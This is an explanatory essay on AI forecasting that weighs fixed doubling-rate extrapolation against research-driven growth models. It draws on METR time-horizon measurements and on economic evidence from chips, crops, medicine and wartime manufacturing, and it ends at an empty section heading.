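# Research investment or a fixed doubling rate: what drives AI progress, and how the answer changes the timing of an AI transition

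## What is the difference between a fixed doubling rate and progress driven by research investment?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve when developers train them with more computing power, when chips do more work for the same money, and when researchers find better training methods. Anyone forecasting when AI will reach some level of ability, such as doing all the cognitive work people now do, has to assume how fast these improvements will continue. A forecaster can assume a fixed doubling rate by estimating the yearly rate of improvement from past data and carrying it forward unchanged. Alternatively, the forecaster can treat that rate as a result of research, so that the forecast depends on how many people, how much money and how much computing power go into looking for improvements.

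Economists call progress at a fixed doubling rate exogenous, because the rate comes from outside the model. Progress is endogenous when its rate depends on something the model also explains, such as research spending. The two assumptions give similar forecasts as long as research inputs grow steadily. The forecasts diverge if that growth slows, or if AI systems begin to do the research themselves.

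### Moore's law and effective compute

The most familiar fixed rate is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, projected that the number of components on a chip would double every 12 months and reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he slowed the future rate to a doubling every two years. Intel's *Press Kit* uses the later version, which can be written as A(t) = A(0) × 2^(t/2), where A(t) is the number of components after t years. In this formula, growth depends only on time, not on the number of engineers or the cost of a factory.

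AI has more moving parts than a component count. The computing power behind a training run (training compute, counted in arithmetic operations) is the money spent multiplied by the number of operations a dollar buys. A third factor is algorithmic efficiency, or how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, compared with an earlier year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest one simple yardstick, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Putting the three together gives effective compute:

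effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The factors multiply, as Hernandez and Brown observed for hardware and algorithmic efficiency in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). If a new chip does twice as many operations per dollar and a new method needs half as many operations for the same result, that result costs a quarter as much.

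In November 2026, *Trends in AI*, published by the research group Epoch AI, reported that the cost of training was rising 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these rates imply that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI finds directly, although the figures cover slightly different years. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency, one of which is threefold a year. Using that estimate, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, spending supplies roughly 45% of that growth, algorithms 40% and chips 15%. The largest part of the trend therefore depends on a willingness to spend more each year, and it would be odd to assume that it will continue automatically.

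Forecasters nonetheless multiply fixed rates. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) use annual rates of 1.4-fold for hardware, 2.8-fold for algorithms and 3.57-fold for investment, or 14-fold in total. They compare the leading developers with a developer who never spends more than $1,000. The small developer still gets the hardware and algorithm gains every year, and because extra compute has diminishing returns, the gap in how well their models predict text eventually shrinks. This result depends on the fixed rates. If the leaders' spending pays for the research behind better chips and algorithms, the small developer's gains would slow when that spending slows.

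### The law of motion

The usual way to let research set the rate comes from the growth economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how much it rises per year. R is research input, which consists of researchers, the computing power they use for experiments and, increasingly, AI systems doing research. The constant δ (delta) sets how productive a unit of research is.

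The exponent λ (lambda) governs what happens when more research goes on at once. If λ is 1, twice the research gives twice the improvement. If λ is 0.5, twice the research gives only about 41% more, because teams duplicate each other's work and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The exponent β (beta) governs how much harder improvements become as the technology advances. Dividing both sides by A makes its role easier to see:

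growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

When β is 1, a technology that is twice as good grows half as fast, in percentage terms, for the same amount of research, whereas when β is 0, its growth rate doesn't depend on how good it already is.

Suppose now that research input grows at a steady rate. For the growth rate of A to be steady too, the right-hand side has to stay constant, so the rise in R^λ must exactly offset the rise in A^β. R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

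growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R = r × growth rate of R

The ratio r, the returns to research, is the number of times the technology doubles along this steady path when cumulative research input doubles. The path is also stable, because growth slows when A runs ahead of it and further gains become harder, and picks up when A lags. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply the same law to AI with experiment compute as the only research input. They argue that compute is growing so fast that half of any departure from the steady path disappears within months.

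A model of this kind, with β above zero, is semi-endogenous, meaning that research drives progress but must keep growing for progress to stay steady. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that other theories are special cases of the same equation. Setting λ and β to zero leaves dA/dt = δA, which is Moore's law with δ as the fixed rate. Setting β to zero and λ to one gives the economist Paul Romer's 1990 model, in which constant research effort sustains constant exponential growth, and growing effort would make growth speed up without limit.

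Romer's version doesn't fit the historical record well. In the leading economies, the number of researchers has risen greatly over more than a century, while the rate of technological development has stayed roughly constant. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give two readings of this record. In the semi-endogenous reading, ideas get harder to find, and the extra researchers were needed just to keep the rate constant. In the other, β and λ are both effectively zero, so extra researchers add very little, perhaps because experiments have to run one after another. The second reading is close to a fixed rate in practice, even though it starts from research.

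Modellers also differ in how much they explain within the model and how much they take as given. Whitfill and colleagues explain algorithmic progress by compute but take the future path of compute as given. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the whole economy, separate equations relate hardware and software progress to research spending, which comes out of an economy that AI is enlarging. *GATE* also assumes physical or mathematical limits on both technologies. As either one nears its limit, its growth rate falls towards zero however much is spent on research. In the evidence, a slowdown near a limit could therefore look much like one caused by stagnant research.

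### Why past data fit both views

If research input has grown exponentially, the law of motion gives exponential growth in the technology, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. A fixed doubling rate also gives a straight line, so the chart cannot distinguish the two explanations. Adding research input to the chart does not settle the question, because both lines would be straight whether research drove the technology or the two merely rose together.

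In AI, inputs and progress have been growing at roughly similar rates. Algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues gather estimates that staff at the leading companies grows two- to threefold a year and the total stock of chips about 3.3-fold. Whitfill and colleagues plot OpenAI's research compute beside the length of task its models can complete, and find two nearly straight lines with almost the same slope. They interpret this as compute driving capability, but the slopes would look the same if capability had been improving on a fixed schedule regardless of compute.

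The same difficulty is well known for other technologies. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) compared two rules on data for 51 products and technologies. Under the first, which they call Moore's law, costs fall at a constant rate over time. Under the second, Wright's law, costs fall by a constant factor each time cumulative production doubles. When λ equals 1, the law of motion has the same form as Wright's law, with cumulative research in place of cumulative production. They call the two rules "observationally equivalent" when cumulative production grows at a constant rate. They also show that the effect of experience is easiest to measure when its growth fluctuates a lot, which it mostly did not in their data.

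The choice of rule hardly matters for a business-as-usual forecast, and Lafond and colleagues regard the time trend as just as good and more convenient. It does matter for predicting what would happen if production or research followed a different path, because that requires a rule that gets the cause right.

Erdil and colleagues propose that a measure of research input should, at minimum, predict progress better than the assumption that λ is zero. Often no available measure passes this test. This does not show that research has no effect, because it is seldom clear what to count. For computer chess, the input could be the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world working on game-playing software, and in a young field the narrow count can grow far faster than the broad one.

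Episodes in which the input left its trend are more informative. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, a 2020 study of patents, cites mixed evidence. For military products in the Second World War, when output rose abruptly, cumulative production and a simple time trend each accounted for about half of the fall in costs. Other technologies kept improving exponentially even though the number of patents in their fields did not grow exponentially. The study treats this as a sign that Moore's law does not depend on effort. That inference seems too strong to me, because patents are only a loose proxy for research.

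### A worked example

In the simplest case, λ and β both equal 1, so r is 1. If research input grows 50% a year, the technology also grows 50% a year and doubles every 1.7 years. A forecaster who saw only the technology's growth would predict a fixed doubling time of 1.7 years, and would be right for as long as research input kept growing at that rate.

With both exponents at 1, the law reduces to dA/dt = δR, so if research levels off, the technology improves by a constant amount each year. If it was growing 50% a year at that point, a continuous rate of 0.405 (the natural logarithm of 1.5), each later year adds 0.405 times the level it had when research levelled off. The first doubling therefore takes 1/0.405, or about 2.5 years. The next doubling has to add twice as much, so it takes about 4.9 years.

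| Assumption | First doubling (years) | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Research-driven, input keeps growing 50% a year | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Research-driven, input growth falls to 25% a year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Research-driven, input stops growing | 2.5 | 4.9 | 9.9 |
| As above, but with λ and β both 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

An eightfold improvement takes about 5 years at the fixed rate and about 17 if research investment does not grow. In the third row, doubling times lengthen gradually towards 3.1 years, the steady value for 25% growth.

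In the last row, r is still 1 and the history before the input levelled off is identical, but the slowdown is far milder. As both exponents shrink towards zero together, the research-driven model approaches the fixed-rate one. Forecasters can infer only the ratio of the exponents from steady past growth. Trammell and Korinek make the same point about the best-known estimates for the wider economy, which cannot show whether λ and β are both low or both high. Knowing r is therefore enough to predict the eventual growth rate under a new trend in research, but not how soon growth will change.

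### Arrival date, length of takeoff and shape

"Timing" can refer to several things, and changing the model doesn't necessarily move them all in the same direction. *GATE* has two thresholds of effective compute that help separate them. At the lower threshold, AI starts to automate a significant share of tasks beyond what it does today, and at the upper one it can do essentially every task in the economy. The arrival date is when effective compute reaches the upper threshold, and takeoff is the time it takes to get there from the lower one.

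Suppose, for illustration, that the upper threshold requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as the lower one. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, takeoff lasts about 3.4 years. If spending on training stopped growing at the lower threshold while chips and algorithms kept improving at their fixed rates, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year and takeoff would last just over 6 years. In a research-driven model, takeoff would last even longer if research budgets also levelled off, because chips and algorithms would then improve more slowly. A slowdown that ended before the lower threshold was reached would delay the arrival date but could leave the length of takeoff almost unchanged.

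AI that does research has the opposite effect. It adds to research input, but mostly late, once the systems are good enough to be useful. A forecast based on research input can therefore have a later start and a shorter takeoff than the fixed-rate version, and its arrival date can be earlier, later or the same.

A fixed doubling rate always produces exponential growth, and lengthening the doubling time only makes the curve flatter. Under the research-driven law, progress can slow, hold steady or accelerate. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider the case where AI has taken over all of AI research. They describe progress as fading if r is below 1, continuing at the same rate if r equals 1, and accelerating if r is above 1, provided nothing else becomes a bottleneck. In the accelerating case, years of advances at today's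 pace could fit into months, and no single doubling time would describe the period.

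## Has the doubling time of AI capability stayed constant?

Many AI forecasts now start from a single trend, the growth of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called the measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR's more recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months, so a forecaster who wants to use a fixed rate has to choose between them.

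### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can score. The human time for a task is normally the geometric mean of the successful attempts. METR then runs an AI model on each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a logistic curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, which can be written as

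probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, H is the model's time horizon, and k sets how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, that probability is one half. If k were 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

Actual results are less smooth than the curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or freelancer who doesn't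 know the project, rather than by an experienced employee.

### From seven months to four

In January 2026, METR released a revised suite of 228 tasks, up from 170 in the original, and used it to re-measure 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The estimated doubling time depends on the suite, but it depends more on where the trend line starts.

| Trend line starts in | Original suite | Revised suite |
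|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR had to reuse the original estimates for the three oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the two fits share some data. Comparing results down each column is more informative. Within the original suite alone, the doubling time falls from 196 days to 109 as the older models are dropped, so new tasks cannot be the whole reason for the faster trend. They did contribute, because the revised suite lowered METR's estimates for versions of GPT-4 and raised them for newer models. METR gives no margin of error for the trend lines that start in 2024, which are based on few models.

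Some forecasters noticed the change earlier. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically.

The latest estimate comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's report of 20 November. They find a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The report adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. The new doubling time, about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days in the table, but the tasks and periods differ, so this doesn't mean that progress has slowed. The new estimate does suggest that the doubling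 time shortened once, around 2023 or 2024, and it gives little support to the idea that it keeps shrinking.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original figures took contractors eight hours or less. The revised suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has human timings for only five and had to estimate the rest. Collecting timings is slow and expensive, since two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work.

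The shortage matters more as models improve, because the 50% point is hard to locate unless a model fails a good share of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the model solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite.

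These problems affect the level of the trend more than its slope. If every human timing were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the trend line would be higher but no steeper. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human timings through the calculation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One untested possibility is that METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. Their times would then be too short, the horizons of the newest models would be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than estimated.

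### Is each doubling the same amount of progress?

A constant doubling time implies steady growth in capability only if each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount of capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has such equal steps. One more degree on a thermometer always means the same amount of extra warmth, but one more point on a benchmark could reflect a small gain in ability or a very large one. On this view, benchmarks can rank models but cannot show whether progress is exponential.

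The same proportional increase in time horizon can be harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a task takes people. The paper found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

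This could explain part of the bend. On the revised suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in early 2025, so models crossed the easy stretch just as the trend steepened. But it probably doesn't explain the whole bend. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 320 minutes, which implies a doubling time of about 3.7 months entirely above the easy stretch. This calculation is crude because it uses only two models, and the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, but the result is close to METR's November estimate.

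### Do other measures show the same change?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. It doesn't rely on METR's human timings, so it is a partly independent check. METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). This change came later than the bend in the time horizon, and we can't infer from one company's scores what happened across the field.

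Epoch AI has also tested several capability metrics for a break in trend. It found acceleration on three, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools. Only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the test could easily have missed a change. Still, computers can check answers in programming and mathematics, and developers have concentrated their training there, so progress may not have sped up as much in other subjects.

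For its November report, METR tested models on work that calls for judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Poor results like these show that AI is less capable at such work, but they provide little evidence of how fast it is improving.

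Naam (2026) challenges the doubling rate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by comparing extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. He converts Capabilities Index scores into a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of roughly 12 and 9 minutes. The gaps shrink to 33-fold and 41-fold when he compares the same models.

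METR would expect much of that gap in level, because it thinks horizons vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of valuable work. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continued, the four-month doubling time would apply to tidy, checkable tasks but be a poor guide to AI's effect on real research. But the comparison so far covers only a few months, and staff may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

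### The case for extrapolating anyway

A trend line requires only a starting level and a slope, and each new AI model tests it. A research-driven model requires assumptions about the returns to research, how well computing power substitutes for people, and how much research AI can do, and a mistake in any of these can change the forecast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and researchers, and finds that it does in 49% of simulations. The share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ about tenfold. The model is useful for showing what to measure, but its overall result gives almost no indication of whether progress would keep accelerating.

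The trend has also held up well when analysts changed the method, as ErnestScribbler's results show. In METR's original work, an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, whose doubling time keeps shrinking.

However, a slope that stays the same under different methods can still change over time, and METR made that comparison on models released up to March 2025, before much of the faster growth. The estimated slope also depends on the starting year chosen for the fit. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, the revised suite's three doubling times would give horizons of about 19, 37 and 93 hours one year later. The 27-hour horizon in METR's November report falls between the first two, but it was measured on different tasks, so it can't settle which slope was right.

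The choice of doubling time matters far more over longer periods. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extend a seven-month doubling time to 2030 and conclude that AI will then be about 200 times as capable as GPT-5. A doubling time of 3.6 months would give a factor of roughly 30,000 over the same period. They also equate a 200-fold increase in time horizon with a 200-fold increase in capability, a step Lewis rejects.

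Cotra, who works at METR, tested the method with a forecast. In January 2026 she calculated that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought this forecast was much too conservative. But METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original median. She may have abandoned a good forecast too soon, or the new tasks may give lower readings than the old ones for the same model.

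Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, from October 2026, scores many more forecasts, made over 18 months. Todd found that superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed that level by July. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

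This record counts against forecasters who assumed that the trend would soon fade. It is weaker evidence for a fixed rate, because people would have underestimated progress either by doubting a steady trend or by extrapolating an old trend that then got steeper.

### What could have changed the slope

A change in the doubling time would rule out a single permanent rate of AI progress, but it wouldn't show that research investment sets that rate. A forecaster could accept that the rate changed once and assume it will stay constant from then on.

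A plausible cause of the first bend is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for correct answers. Developers have used it heavily since 2024 to produce reasoning models. It works best where a computer can check the answer, which is where Epoch AI found acceleration. This training started as a small share of developers' total computing power, so they could at first expand it much faster than the total. Once its share is large, it can grow only as fast as the total, and the extra speed should fade.

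Faster spending explains the early steepening of the time-horizon trend less well. In a plot by Whitfill and colleagues, OpenAI's computing power followed a nearly straight line until 2025, so even if computing power drives the time horizon, something else must have steepened the trend before then.

Help from AI is also unlikely to have started the speed-up, because the best models at the beginning of 2024 had horizons of only a few minutes, too short to take over much research. It more plausibly explains the speed-up since late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to help from AI, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a range of about 1.3-fold to threefold for the overall speed-up. Unlike the boost from a new training method, the boost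 from AI help could grow as the models improve.

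## Does research spending explain progress in chips and other technologies?

AI's record is short, and its doubling time has already changed at least once. Older technologies have decades of data on both progress and the research behind it. Computer chips are the best-known case of a fixed doubling rate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

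### The research behind Moore's law

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a technology's yearly growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If research productivity were constant, a team of fixed size could double the number of transistors on a chip every two years indefinitely, and a team 18 times as large would make that number grow at 18 times the rate.

They measured research by spending rather than by counting researchers. They added up the research and development (R&D) spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, then divided the total by the average income of American men with a university degree. This gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired, even if some of it went on equipment. Adjusting only for consumer prices would be misleading, because wages rise as technology improves, so the same research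 team costs more each year even after inflation.

Many of these companies also do research on other things, so Bloom and colleagues estimated each firm's semiconductor research from the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. Depending on how they used the patent shares, research effort grew between 8-fold and 26-fold. Intel's grew 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the rise of one company.

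They assumed that progress itself grew at a steady 35% a year, the continuous rate that gives a doubling every two years. Because this rate was held constant, the 18-fold rise in research effort implies an 18-fold fall in research productivity. With λ set to 1 in the law of motion, these growth rates give a β of 0.2 and returns to research, r, of about 5, which means that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about five times for each doubling of research input.

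The same equation gives a rough idea of what would have happened if research had stayed at its 1971 level. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the transistor count by about three million. With constant research and a β of 0.2, the count would have grown only about a thousandfold, and by 2014 each doubling would have taken about eight years. On this view, the chip industry kept its doubling time constant by spending more and more on research.

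How much the extra spending helped depends on λ. If λ is 0.5, β has to be 0.1 to fit the same history, and the transistor count would have grown about 9,000-fold even if spending had stayed at its 1971 level. Bloom and colleagues prefer a λ of 1, partly because their measure already gives less weight to less talented researchers, who earn less.

### Crops and medicine

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell in almost every area they studied, although the size of the fall depends heavily on what they counted as research.

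| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold fall |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold fall |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold fall |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold rise |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold fall |
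| Cancer survival, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold fall |
| Heart disease deaths, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold fall |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold fall |

American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Growth averaged about 1.5% a year and did not speed up as research budgets rose. Cotton is the one exception in the table, and only when research on pesticides and herbicides is included.

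Progress in medicine is harder to measure. The number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year has shown little trend, while the industry's research effort has grown ninefold. For cancer and heart disease, Bloom and colleagues measured output by the years of life saved through falling death rates, and input by the number of scientific publications. Each published clinical trial on cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006. Research productivity for cancer had risen until the mid-1980s, however, so progress in a field can get easier before it gets harder. Publications are also a weak measure of effort, since researchers can write more papers about the same amount of work. When Bloom and colleagues counted all cancer publications instead of only clinical trials, the measured fall in research productivity was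 just 1.2-fold.

The estimates of β range from 0.2 for chips to 3.4 for the whole economy and about 7 for corn. Chips therefore have the mildest diminishing returns of the fields studied, and their research productivity fell so far because the industry expanded its research so quickly. Part of the range comes from the choice of units. Measuring chips by the square root of the transistor count, for example, would halve their growth rate and double β, so a forecaster can't simply apply the value for crops or chips to AI.

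The sign of β does carry over, since nearly every estimate was above zero. Cunningham and colleagues use this result from traditional industries as the starting point for their model of AI, in which AI can also help do the research.

### Did the research cause the progress?

Bloom and colleagues tested whether research productivity is constant and found clearly that it is not, but they did not test whether extra research has any effect. If chips had improved on a fixed schedule regardless of spending, while research budgets grew along with the industry's profits, the calculation for Moore's law would still show an 18-fold fall in research productivity.

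Progress could also have caused the spending. As chips improved, people found new uses for them, and larger sales could pay for more research. Bloom and colleagues attribute the rapid growth of chip research to demand for computing across the economy. But the research may still have been necessary. The industry often treated the two-year doubling as a target. If companies spent whatever it took to meet that target, budgets rose because each doubling was harder than the last, and the doubling time would have lengthened without the added spending.

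Some research may also have stopped contributing to progress. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may have shifted towards "defensive" R&D, which protects their market position. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tracks the patents of US firms over 45 years and finds that the average number of patents per unit of R&D has been rising. Firms whose patenting grows faster still have faster productivity growth, but the part of productivity growth that patents do not account for has weakened. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

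This is a serious objection to measuring ideas by company growth. It is weaker for chips, where Bloom and colleagues measured progress by transistor counts. Patents also range from major advances to trivial ones, so patents per dollar can rise while technical progress per dollar falls.

### Moore's law against Wright's law

One way to look for a cause is to test the two rules for falling costs introduced earlier, Moore's law, which depends on time, and Wright's law, which depends on cumulative production and comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 work on aircraft manufacturing. As formulas, they are:

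Moore's law: cost = C × e^(−mt)

Wright's law: cost = C × Q^(−w)

Here C is a constant, t is time, Q is cumulative production, and m and w set how fast costs fall. The usual explanation for Wright's law is learning by doing, in which manufacturers find better methods as they make more units. Production can serve as a rough measure of the total effort that has gone into a product, although it is not the same as research.

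Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these and other rules on 62 technologies, including chemicals, transistors, solar panels and beer. They fitted each rule to the data up to a given year, used it to predict later costs, and compared the predictions with the actual costs. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was only slightly behind, and the difference in how fast their errors grew was borderline statistically significant. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between rules.

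Even this narrow win overstates the practical advantage of Wright's law, because the test used actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. In later work on experience curves, Lafond and colleagues found that the errors of the two rules were highly correlated, so when one rule gave a poor forecast for a technology, the other usually did too.

Nagy and colleagues explain the near tie by noting that the two rules are equivalent when production grows steadily, as Devendra Sahal first pointed out. Suppose cumulative production Q grows exponentially at rate g, so that Q is proportional to e^(gt). Moore's law makes cost proportional to e^(−mt), which is then proportional to Q^(−m/g). This is Wright's law with w = m/g. If production grows 20% a year and costs fall 10% a year, w will be 0.5 whether or not production contributes to the fall in costs.

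Production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology in the data, and the measured values of w were close to m/g. Nagy and colleagues also tried an equation with both time and cumulative production. It fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. When two variables rise together so smoothly, a statistical fit can attribute progress to each in almost arbitrary proportions.

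### A test from the Second World War

To tell the two rules apart, researchers need products whose output changed abruptly for reasons unrelated to their cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found such products in American military production during the Second World War (*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, 2020).

In ordinary markets, lower prices increase sales, which can make production experience appear to cut costs when it doesn't. Suppose costs fall 5% a year for reasons unrelated to experience, demand grows 5% a year independently of price, and each 1% fall in price adds 1% to sales. Production then grows 10% a year. An analyst who fits Wright's law to these figures will conclude that each doubling of production cuts costs by 29%, even though experience has no effect.

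During the war, battlefield needs largely determined demand. US defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. From March 1942, the government's criteria for placing contracts put speed of delivery first and did not include price. Orders for many products later levelled off or fell, so cumulative production no longer followed a smooth exponential path.

Ford's M-20 armoured car shows why this helps. Monthly output peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed for each car kept falling. This counts against the idea that high current output was making the cars cheaper. Accumulated experience could explain the pattern, but so could the passing of time, which is why Lafond and colleagues combined data on many products. Their basic equation was

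change in log cost = −a − b × change in log cumulative production

The term a is the time trend, meaning the fall in cost that happens regardless of how much of the product is made, and b is the effect of experience. They estimated both from three datasets.

| Data | Cost reduction per doubling of cumulative production | Share of the cost decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
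| Unit costs of 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

The roughly even split mentioned earlier is based on these shares. The labour-hours result is the most secure, since it barely changed when Lafond and colleagues gave each product its own time trend. The same change made the estimated effect of experience on contract prices disappear, although the margin of error was too wide to rule out their original estimate. The shares also depend on their estimate of how much experience manufacturers had before the war, and other plausible estimates could raise the time trend's share of the cost decline to about 70%.

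The time trend includes any improvement unrelated to a product's own output, such as methods borrowed from other industries and the results of government research, which grew very fast during the war. It therefore can't be treated as progress that needs no research. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly R&D figures for each product, so they couldn't separate the effects of research from those of practice on the factory floor. The study is good evidence that effort reduces costs, but much weaker evidence of how fast costs would fall if research stopped growing everywhere.

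An even split would still matter for a forecast. Suppose a technology's cost halves every two years, and half of that decline is due to a genuine time trend. If production stopped growing, the halving time would gradually lengthen to four years and stay there. In a model where research alone drives progress, the halving time would keep lengthening if research were held constant.

### Second-wave growth models

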